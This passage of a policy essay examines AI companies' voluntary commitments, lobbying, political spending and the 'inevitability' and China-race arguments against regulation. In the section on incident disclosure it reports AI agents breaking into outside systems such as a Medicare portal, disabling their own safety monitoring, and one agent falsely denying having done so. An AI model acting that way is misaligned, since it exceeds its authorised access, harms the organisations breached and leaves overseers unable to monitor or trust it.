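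| White House, 2023 | 16 | Rewards for people who report flaws | Protection of model weights |
| Seoul, 2024 | 20 | A published framework by February 2025 | Willingness to stop at a dangerous threshold |
| White House accord, 2026 | 6 | An outside auditor by 31 December | Whether the internal controls work |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 10 | Very little, as it has no deadlines | Whether companies share every serious incident |

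Companies could therefore keep all the promises that are easy to check while neglecting the ones that matter most in an emergency. The table doesn't show that they have done so, but because they could, a good record on the easily checked promises should reassure people only a little.

### Telling people when something goes wrong

The accidents of 2026 tested one of the hardest promises. By the end of September, three of the accord's signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had disclosed that their models had gone beyond their test environments. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission.

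OpenAI disclosed the most. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two more recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents had then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A company interested only in its image would probably not have volunteered that, and other developers can learn from it.

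But the company still decided when to tell people. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

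What went wrong depends on when OpenAI itself learned of the breach. If the company knew in June, it left a government unaware for about three months that a health system's computers had been breached. If it found out only in September, it may have reported the breach promptly, but its monitoring had missed an agent breaking into a foreign government's portal. A promise to share information would help only with the first failure, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed.

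Either way, the delay mattered, because until an organisation knows about a break-in, it can't close the hole, look for copied records or warn the people affected, and other intruders can get in the same way. Ordinary data-breach laws are little help here because they usually put the duty to report on the organisation that held the data, which in this case was the last to know.

The public also relied on the press for part of the story. On the day of the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu noted. An incident report can accurately describe what an agent did and still omit which manager had been warned that it might happen. Companies have little reason to volunteer that information, since it is the most useful to anyone who wants to sue them.

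The number of incidents a company has disclosed is a poor basis for ranking it against others. OpenAI may have a long list because its agents misbehave more, because it searches harder, or because it is more honest about what it finds. Another company's short list could reflect good safeguards or poor monitoring. The companies that disclose most also get the bad headlines, while those that disclose little look safe. Requiring every developer to report incidents would remove that disadvantage.

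SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but its definition of such an incident did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. In October the Super Intelligence Force warned the companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Its first action was a response to a smaller incident than the Medicare breach. A State Department spokesman said in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications while being tested.

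The task force then assigned one of its leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, to build a system for the companies to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force's first official meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, so for now a company that reports late risks a complaint from the government but not a fine.

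## What do AI companies do when binding rules are proposed?

Since 2022, legislators in Europe and the United States have proposed several laws that would let a public body fine AI companies. The companies have responded in different ways. Anthropic endorsed a California bill that OpenAI tried to get around, and Elon Musk backed an earlier one that Google and Meta opposed. Some companies have publicly asked for regulation while privately asking officials for less of it.

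### Europe's AI Act, 2022 to 2023

The first draft of the EU's AI Act put its heaviest duties on high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants. General-purpose models like OpenAI's GPT-3 didn't fit this scheme well, because the same model can be used to write poems or screen job applicants. Some European policymakers therefore wanted to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk regardless of their use, which would have put the duties on the developer.

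In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing against treating GPT-3 as high-risk by itself. The paper said customers could use GPT-3 in high-risk ways. On that view, customers would have to do most of the work of complying with the law. *Time* obtained the paper and published it in June 2023.

By then Sam Altman was the best-known executive calling for regulation. In May 2023 he told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. Eight days later, in London, he said OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but he dropped the threat within days. The two positions are compatible, since someone can want strict rules for very powerful models and light ones for GPT-3. But OpenAI was asking for strict rules mainly for future models and light ones for a product it was already selling.

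The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act gave developers of general-purpose models separate duties rather than treating the models as high-risk. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing those duties with "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The French developer Mistral had been lobbying for lighter rules with help from Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, cites O as an example of the revolving door between government and industry. The final Act kept binding duties for general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most powerful.

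### California's two attempts

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Musk supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies.

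Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it, and they accepted several of its suggestions. They removed the attorney general's power to sue over poor precautions before any harm or imminent threat, and they dropped a planned state agency for frontier models. Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not fully endorse it. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how risky their uses were.

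In *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, Miller (2024) reported that David Evan Harris, who once worked on responsible AI at Meta and had helped California legislators write other AI bills, said companies worked behind the scenes to weaken or kill bills they disliked. Harris was one participant with strong views, but the SB 1047 amendments show that a company could openly get a bill softened. Miller also reported that Amodei told AI safety experts, two months after the veto, that mandatory testing would be needed within about a year.

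Wiener's second attempt became SB 53, the 2025 law that requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it.

In August 2025 OpenAI sought a way around California's proposed AI law. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, suggested to Governor Newsom that the state treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Both were voluntary, so companies could have satisfied the state law by making promises elsewhere. Newsom signed the law without this general exemption, though it does let the state accept an equivalent federal procedure for reporting incidents.

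### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies.

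Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on unsafe releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but developers still had to report incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result. Amodei has since listed RAISE among the laws Anthropic helped to pass, but the company's public support seems to have come only after the amendments.

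Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the laws goes as far as the release ban that New York's legislators first passed.

### The drive to override state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI advised on the Trump administration's AI plan. It proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state bills, of which it counted 781.

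The House's moratorium would have given companies relief from state AI regulation without requiring their cooperation in return. Amodei opposed it in the *New York Times*, calling it too blunt and asking for a federal transparency standard. After the Senate removed it, supporters tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill but failed. Trump issued an order against state laws in December, but it could not repeal them.

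By September 2026, after the attacks by OpenAI's agents, campaigners wanted much more than to preserve state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups urged Senate leaders to let the government set binding standards, require independent audits, and allow states to go further. But none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

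### Europe's delay

The AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one. The EU has since moved the main date for these requirements from August 2026 to December 2027.

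Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission had uncritically adopted the industry's demand to "simplify" the Act. Industry pressure probably did matter, but the Commission also had its own good reason for the delay, because the technical standards were missing. Most of the companies that signed the letter use AI in other products and don't build frontier models. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, so the delay is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google wanted.

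Birhane and colleagues note that companies helped draft the voluntary code of practice for those general-purpose models, and that each draft was weaker than the last until protections for human rights became optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that Europe was on the wrong path.

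### Amodei's request for mandatory testing

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* is the most detailed request from a frontier company for rules that could stop its own products. Amodei explained that Anthropic had supported only transparency laws until then because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a rigid law might have made companies spend their effort on tests that turned out not to matter. Amodei had seen this happen with Anthropic's own framework, and gave that as the reason for having mixed feelings about SB 1047.

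According to Amodei, the evidence had changed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had shown that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through hacking, and he thought biological risks might soon follow. The essay compared AI with cars, drugs and aircraft, and used the Federal Aviation Administration as a model for regulation.

Under Anthropic's proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the results showed unacceptable risks, the government could block the model's release. Developers would also have to protect their model weights, hire people to try to break into their systems, and report serious incidents promptly.

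These are real concessions. SB 53 mostly requires a company to publish its own rules and follow them, but this proposal would let officials block the release of a finished model, perhaps after Anthropic had spent a great deal training it. The proposal would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so Anthropic would no longer have to be careful alone.

The essay leaves open whether a government agency or government-authorised private firms would do the testing. Using private firms could repeat the FAA's trouble with Boeing if developers choose and pay their own testers. Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favouritism. These are reasonable when officials can block a company's main product, but strong safeguards would give a rejected developer more ways to delay a decision in court.

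Amodei promised substantial financial backing for the proposal. Yet by October Anthropic was circulating the draft bill that Hashim judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. This may be innocent, since a lobbyist might offer Congress a modest bill because it is more likely to pass. But a company that wants strict rules can usually propose them and let its opponents push for compromises.

### Congress in late 2026

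OpenAI moved towards federal regulation in September 2026, though not consistently. On 14 September, two days after the four chief executives called for slower progress, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the talks would let the industry police itself.

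The next day Lehane said OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits of the largest companies. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the company had never supported a federal requirement for outside assessment. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which also required audits.

According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, each of the three main proposals before Congress in December would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

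- **The FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would not set binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act.** This is Senator Schiff's licensing bill.
- **The SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

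None of the three bills was law, and OpenAI's support for parts of one doesn't commit it to the others. Lehane's endorsement came before the revisions. The MONITOR Act would be the best test of the companies' sincerity, because it comes closest to the licensing that Altman recommended in 2023 and the power to block releases that Amodei requested in June.

### Lobbying money

OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as much as before, and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than the chip maker Nvidia in the second quarter.

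The AI industry's spending on lobbying jumped again in the third quarter, as Congress became more likely to regulate, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology firm.

These totals show how much a company cares about legislation, but not what it wants the legislation to do. Anthropic raised its spending fastest in the half-year when it asked for mandatory testing. Large companies like Google and Meta also lobby on privacy, taxes, antitrust and much else, so only part of their spending concerns AI.

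### The rival political funds

Election spending has been much larger. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The donors were copying the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC Fairshake spent heavily in 2024 to reward friendly politicians and punish critics.

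Leading the Future, the largest AI political spending network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. Brockman's donations are personal, but they make OpenAI's stated support for regulation less credible.

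Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections. The condition may limit election spending less than it appears to, because a group that receives money for its other work can save its unrestricted donations for campaigns.

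Meta has separate funds for state elections. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the company had committed $65 million to them.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in New York. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores in the June primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores lost, even though Public First, which wanted more regulation, had spent more. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

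AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. As voters turned against data centres and worried about their jobs, the PACs became more cautious. Five days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. This was the most the AI groups spent on any competitive general-election race. Graham lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported also lost, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

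The results are a poor guide to what voters think about frontier AI laws. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost whatever the AI networks did. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but someone can dislike a data centre because of electricity prices and have no opinion on model testing.

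The money could still affect legislation without winning many elections. A state legislator who saw Bores face $8 million of hostile advertising may hesitate to write a bill like the RAISE Act. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) similarly argues that cryptocurrency super PACs owe much of their influence in Congress to lawmakers' fear of them. That fear should now be weaker, since about half of Fairshake's $154.5 million in spending went to losing candidates.

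### Less visible channels

Companies also influence laws in ways that don't appear in spending reports. In January and February 2024 Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including present and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewees most often named these six channels:

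| Channel | What it means | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Putting the company's case to officials directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers and think tanks, for example by funding them | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' respect for prestigious people and firms | 7 |
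| Media capture | Influencing news coverage that officials and voters see | 7 |

The counts show which channels experts noticed and don't measure whether those channels worked. The interviewers showed people a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees didn't think the industry had captured American AI policy, although many were worried about its influence. When they described what capture might look like, most feared weak rules or none at all. Some mentioned shifting duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them, much as OpenAI had proposed in Europe.

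Donations were not among the six most common answers. Leading the Future started about 18 months after the interviews, so donations might well rank higher in a similar study today.

In a broader 2026 study, Birhane and colleagues listed 27 ways for companies to capture regulation and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which were from Reuters. The most common were influencing public debate and knowledge, and avoiding or disputing existing laws on matters such as copyright and privacy. Companies and officials most often justified these actions by saying that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape or harms the national interest.

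This study adds to Wei and colleagues' interviews by covering the arguments that accompany the lobbying, and it focuses more on governments that help the companies. But journalists write about conflicts and scandals more than about routine meetings, so the study can't show how common each method is. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how far capture had gone.

Company influence may also grow with the industry. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects AI companies to lobby against any future attempt to restrain AI development, partly because their leaders tend to believe in its benefits. Still, Barnett considers this influence reversible, unlike the release of a dangerous model.

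### The companies' reasons

Companies that oppose state laws usually say that dozens of conflicting rules would be impossible to follow. A developer offers the same model everywhere, so one badly written state law could affect users in all fifty states. The argument is strongest against the hundreds of bills on chatbots, hiring, deepfakes and other subjects that OpenAI counted in 2025.

The complaint about conflicting laws is much weaker for frontier safety. The three state laws cover the same subjects, and New York's legislators deliberately moved theirs closer to California's. California gives a developer 15 days to report most serious incidents and New York gives it 72 hours, so a company that meets New York's deadline will normally meet both. The complaint also doesn't justify a moratorium that would have put no federal safety standard in place of the state laws.

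Objections to how a bill is drafted are often fair. California's computation threshold was out of date within months of the law taking effect, and Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for relying on model size. A legislature can respond by letting a regulator update the details. But legislators dropped the agency planned in SB 1047 while trying to satisfy the bill's critics. A company that wants flexible rules but opposes giving anyone the power to change them is in effect asking to keep that power for itself.

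The third common reason companies give for opposing binding rules is competition with China, which relies on the claim that someone else will build dangerous systems anyway. This argument applies more to bills that require a licence, which could delay a model by months, than to bills that require companies to publish a safety framework, which doesn't delay a model.

### How well the record fits forestalling

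| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Opposed it | Lukewarm support after amendments | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | Wanted voluntary agreements to count as compliance | Endorsed it | Law |
| RAISE Act | Welcomed the amended version | Criticised the first version, welcomed the amended one | Law, with weaker duties |
| Moratorium on state laws | Had asked for relief from state bills | Opposed it | Removed by the Senate |
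| FRONTIER Act | Supported parts, including audits | Circulated a draft bill that Hashim judged weaker | Still before Congress |

SB 53 is the nearest thing to a controlled test. It legally required companies to publish a safety framework, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised in Seoul to do. Both already had frameworks, so the law should have added little burden. Anthropic accepted it and OpenAI tried to avoid it, which suggests that OpenAI valued being able to change or ignore its promises. That response and OpenAI's request for relief from state laws that March are good evidence that it was using voluntary measures to avoid binding ones, at least until 2025.

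OpenAI's more recent conduct is harder to interpret. Since August 2026 it has asked California to strengthen SB 53 and Congress to require audits. The forestalling model can explain this too, because once a law looks likely, a company gains more from shaping it than from opposing it. But we would also expect these requests if the company's executives were alarmed by what their agents had done.

Meta fits the forestalling claim less well than its critics might expect. It refused to sign Europe's voluntary code and put money into state elections, so it has mostly tried to avoid law by opposing it directly. Leading the Future has done the same. Andreessen and Horowitz run an investment firm, not an AI laboratory, and can fund political advertising without having a safety framework. Musk's position is odder, because he supported SB 1047 when xAI had barely begun to regulate itself.

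Anthropic fits the claim least. It has endorsed binding laws when rivals opposed them, fought the moratorium, and asked for a regulator that could stop its own models. But its support has often required little sacrifice. It preferred softer versions of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, and SB 53 didn't prevent it from dropping its promise to pause, which it did five months after the law was signed. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would burden it more, and its October draft gives some reason to doubt that it would support them as they stand.

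## Does calling AI progress inevitable shift responsibility from its makers?

Companies that tell legislators China will build whatever America forbids are presenting AI as inevitable. If AI will arrive regardless of what anyone decides, there is little point in blaming a company for building it or asking voters whether they want it.

The inevitability narrative usually combines three claims: somebody will build the technology, no government can slow it down, and this company must therefore build it. None of them follows from the others. Somebody will go on selling cigarettes, for example, but taxes and advertising bans have cut smoking, and the fact that others sell cigarettes gives a health charity no reason to sell them too.

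A company that claims somebody will build advanced AI needs evidence about how many groups have the chips, money and staff to do it, and whether they would go ahead. If it claims that governments can't slow AI down, it needs evidence about what states can enforce, including together. If it claims that it should build AI itself, it also has to show that it would do the job better than whoever took its place, and that joining the race wouldn't make everyone else go faster.

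### What executives and officials say

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was "inherently part of the technological path we are on". They thought stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail, "so we have to get it right". That "we" could mean humanity or OpenAI, and the argument gives OpenAI a reason to build superintelligence only if "we" means OpenAI.

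Altman has since emphasized choice more. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, he called on 30 November 2026 for "deliberate choices" about the future and for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people. But he still thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that humanity was entering a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). He also called AI "such a glittering prize" that restraining it would be very difficult. That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing it down. The two positions are compatible if governments and companies can delay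 AI by months but can't halt it.

The claims that a pause is "infeasible" and that it is "undesirable" still need separate support. In that passage Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. These are mostly reasons not to want a pause, and do little to show that one is impossible. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, so he doesn't think the existence of rivals would always justify carrying on.

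Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race", and complained that American states might produce 50 new sets of regulations. He softened the prediction within hours. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, points out in its report *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) that Nvidia also promotes "sovereign AI", its term for a country's ability to produce its own AI. A government that decides it needs sovereign AI will have to buy a lot of chips, often from Nvidia.

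American officials talk more about winning than about inevitability. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Vance's warning makes sense only if governments can slow AI a great deal.

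Amodei supports American export controls on advanced chips, which also rest on the assumption that a government can slow AI, at least in another country. Brennan and colleagues add that the Biden and Trump administrations both used investment, executive powers and a lack of regulation to push American firms ahead. If that help speeds up AI development, withdrawing some of it should have the opposite effect.

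### How a choice becomes a forecast

Critics think that calling AI progress inevitable presents companies' decisions as facts about the future. A company decides to spend billions on a larger model, then describes the result as the next stage that technology is about to reach. Officials plan for its arrival by finding electricity for the data centres and retraining for the workers. The public is asked how it will adapt, but not about the original decision.

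Brennan and colleagues make this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. They say talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability", the idea being that if one company doesn't build it, another will. They say it also gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI already in use. One of their examples is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's effect on the climate by saying that people aren't organised to solve climate change anyway. On this reasoning, politics will fail and AGI has the best chance of solving the problem, so the world should build more data centres.

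The political communication scholar David Karpf considers this an old habit in Silicon Valley. Karpf (2024) compared Altman's predictions with earlier ones about dot-com companies, nanotechnology, cryptocurrency and robotics, and argued that such stories keep "regulators and regular people sidelined" while entrepreneurs get on with business. He also thought the technologies never quite work out as promised. That now looks wrong for AI, which has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. But the critics' main argument doesn't depend on AI failing. Railways worked, and governments still decided who could build them and how much the operators could charge.

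The technology entrepreneur Judy Estrin goes further, arguing that the feeling of inevitability is itself evidence of manipulation (Estrin, in *The Case Against AI Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*). That is too strong, since something can feel inevitable because it is very likely. The University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* reports a more careful argument, that the people with power over technological choices shape the future and find it convenient if technology seems to be in charge.

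In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that prominent debates about AI's future are philosophical disagreements about how technology changes more than disputes over material facts. If they are right, critics who are sure that society can redirect AI also rely on a theory of history.

These critics also haven't measured whether people who hear that AI is inevitable stop asking for rules. Employees of leading AI companies must hear the claim often, yet some of them called for a slowdown in 2026, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. The claim may be more persuasive to officials who were already looking for a reason to delay rules.

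### The race with China

In Washington, the most influential version of the claim is that if America slows down, China will win. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules now because they expect faster AI development to make their countries safer later. Abiri argues that this policy makes sense only under three assumptions.

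**The lead has to last.** Abiri cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. These figures come from people voting on which chatbot's answer is better, so they are a rough guide to which country leads in science or hacking. A short lead might also matter a lot if the leading country used its AI to speed up further research. But if Chinese companies catch up partly by copying American methods, an American slowdown would slow them too.

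The argument assumes that rules would slow AI development a lot. Abiri cites research that generally finds environmental regulation has small effects on competitiveness. How well that finding applies to AI depends on the rule, since licensing would cause much longer delays than transparency requirements.

**Speed has to make the country safer overall.** Abiri thinks speed would make it less safe, because capabilities spread. If an American company releases a model that can help design a biological weapon, America's enemies can use it too.

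People have also used the race argument in disputes that had little to do with the pace of frontier AI. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate appearance included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. According to Brennan and colleagues, opponents of a federal data protection law and of antitrust reforms in 2022 also invoked an AI arms race. In the 1980s, anxiety about Japan helped the Reagan administration justify spending a billion dollars on a computing programme that failed to meet its own goals. People who raise the same objection to so many laws deserve some suspicion, but they may still be right about China.

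China is competing with the United States in AI. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to take the lead in critical AI technologies, and in 2023 the government dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance. Officials in each country can therefore cite competition from the other. But China kept compulsory security assessments and required companies to register their algorithms. The voluntary partnership OpenAI proposed to the White House in 2025 would have left American companies with fewer binding duties of this kind than their Chinese rivals.

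The argument is also much weaker against a joint slowdown than against a unilateral one. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety, and in November he praised the White House for taking steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. A hotline wouldn't slow anyone down, but it shows that the two governments can cooperate on AI while competing.

### When racing is the best choice

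The best defence of the companies is that they face a collective-action problem, in which each might prefer a slower race but none can get one by stopping alone. A simple game shows when this is true. Suppose a company and its rival each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. The first number in each cell is the company's payoff and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
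|---|---|---|
| **Company restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Company races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the company gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the company gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, when they could have had 3 by both holding back. An executive in this position can sincerely want to slow down and still choose to race.

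Now suppose that if one or both companies race, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that lowers each company's payoff by 10, whoever caused it. Each company's expected payoff then falls by 2 unless both hold back.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company restrains** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **Company races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If the rival races, the company should still race, because losing 1 is better than losing 2. But if the rival holds back, the company now does better by 1 if it holds back too. Since the possible gain and loss from holding back are equal, the company should hold back whenever it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same. If a second racer raised the chance of disaster from 20% to more than 30%, holding back would be best whatever the rival did.

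People who say the race can't be stopped usually assume the first table. But an executive who really believes that AI could kill everyone, including the winners, should think the second is closer to the truth. In that case, the companies mostly lack trust in each other, and inspections that let each see what the others are doing might solve the problem.

Trust gets harder with more companies. If a company has five rivals, each 90% likely to hold back independently of the others, the chance that all five do is only 59%. If one rival racing ahead is enough for mutual restraint to fail, a 59% chance barely makes holding back worthwhile.

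Even the first table is a poor argument against regulation. If a government fined any company 2 for racing, the payoff for racing alone would fall to 2, and the payoff for racing together would fall to −1 each. Each company would then do better by holding back, whatever the other did. A company that says competition forces it to race is therefore giving a good reason for a law that binds its competitors too. Such a law doesn't solve the problem of a rival it can't reach, which is why so much of the argument comes back to China.

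In September 2026 Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other laboratories, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). Under either table a company would want a joint slowdown, but only under the second would each company keep to it without a penalty for breaking it. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment, as Landymore reported. Neither table predicts such a delay from a company that expects its rivals to race.

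Six weeks may do Anthropic little harm. Being careful may also benefit the company in ways the tables leave out. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He gives no figures and clearly benefits from the story, but it is plausible in an industry short of skilled people. He also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

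### "If we don't, someone else will"

A company can be right that its rivals will build AI anyway and still be wrong to build it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of its examples is a job in a chemical weapons laboratory that somebody else will take if you turn it down. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College course notes on the paper, Glover accepted in principle that an action isn't wrong if it makes no difference to what happens. But he thought people often wrongly believe that their actions make no difference.

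One mistake in arguing that someone else would build it anyway is what Glover called a size illusion. A donor may conclude that a donation won't help because it won't end a famine, even though it may save someone's life. Similarly, a company that left the AI race wouldn't end it, but competitors rarely do exactly the same thing on the same day, so leaving might delay a dangerous model by a few months. That could give hospitals and banks time to fix their computers.

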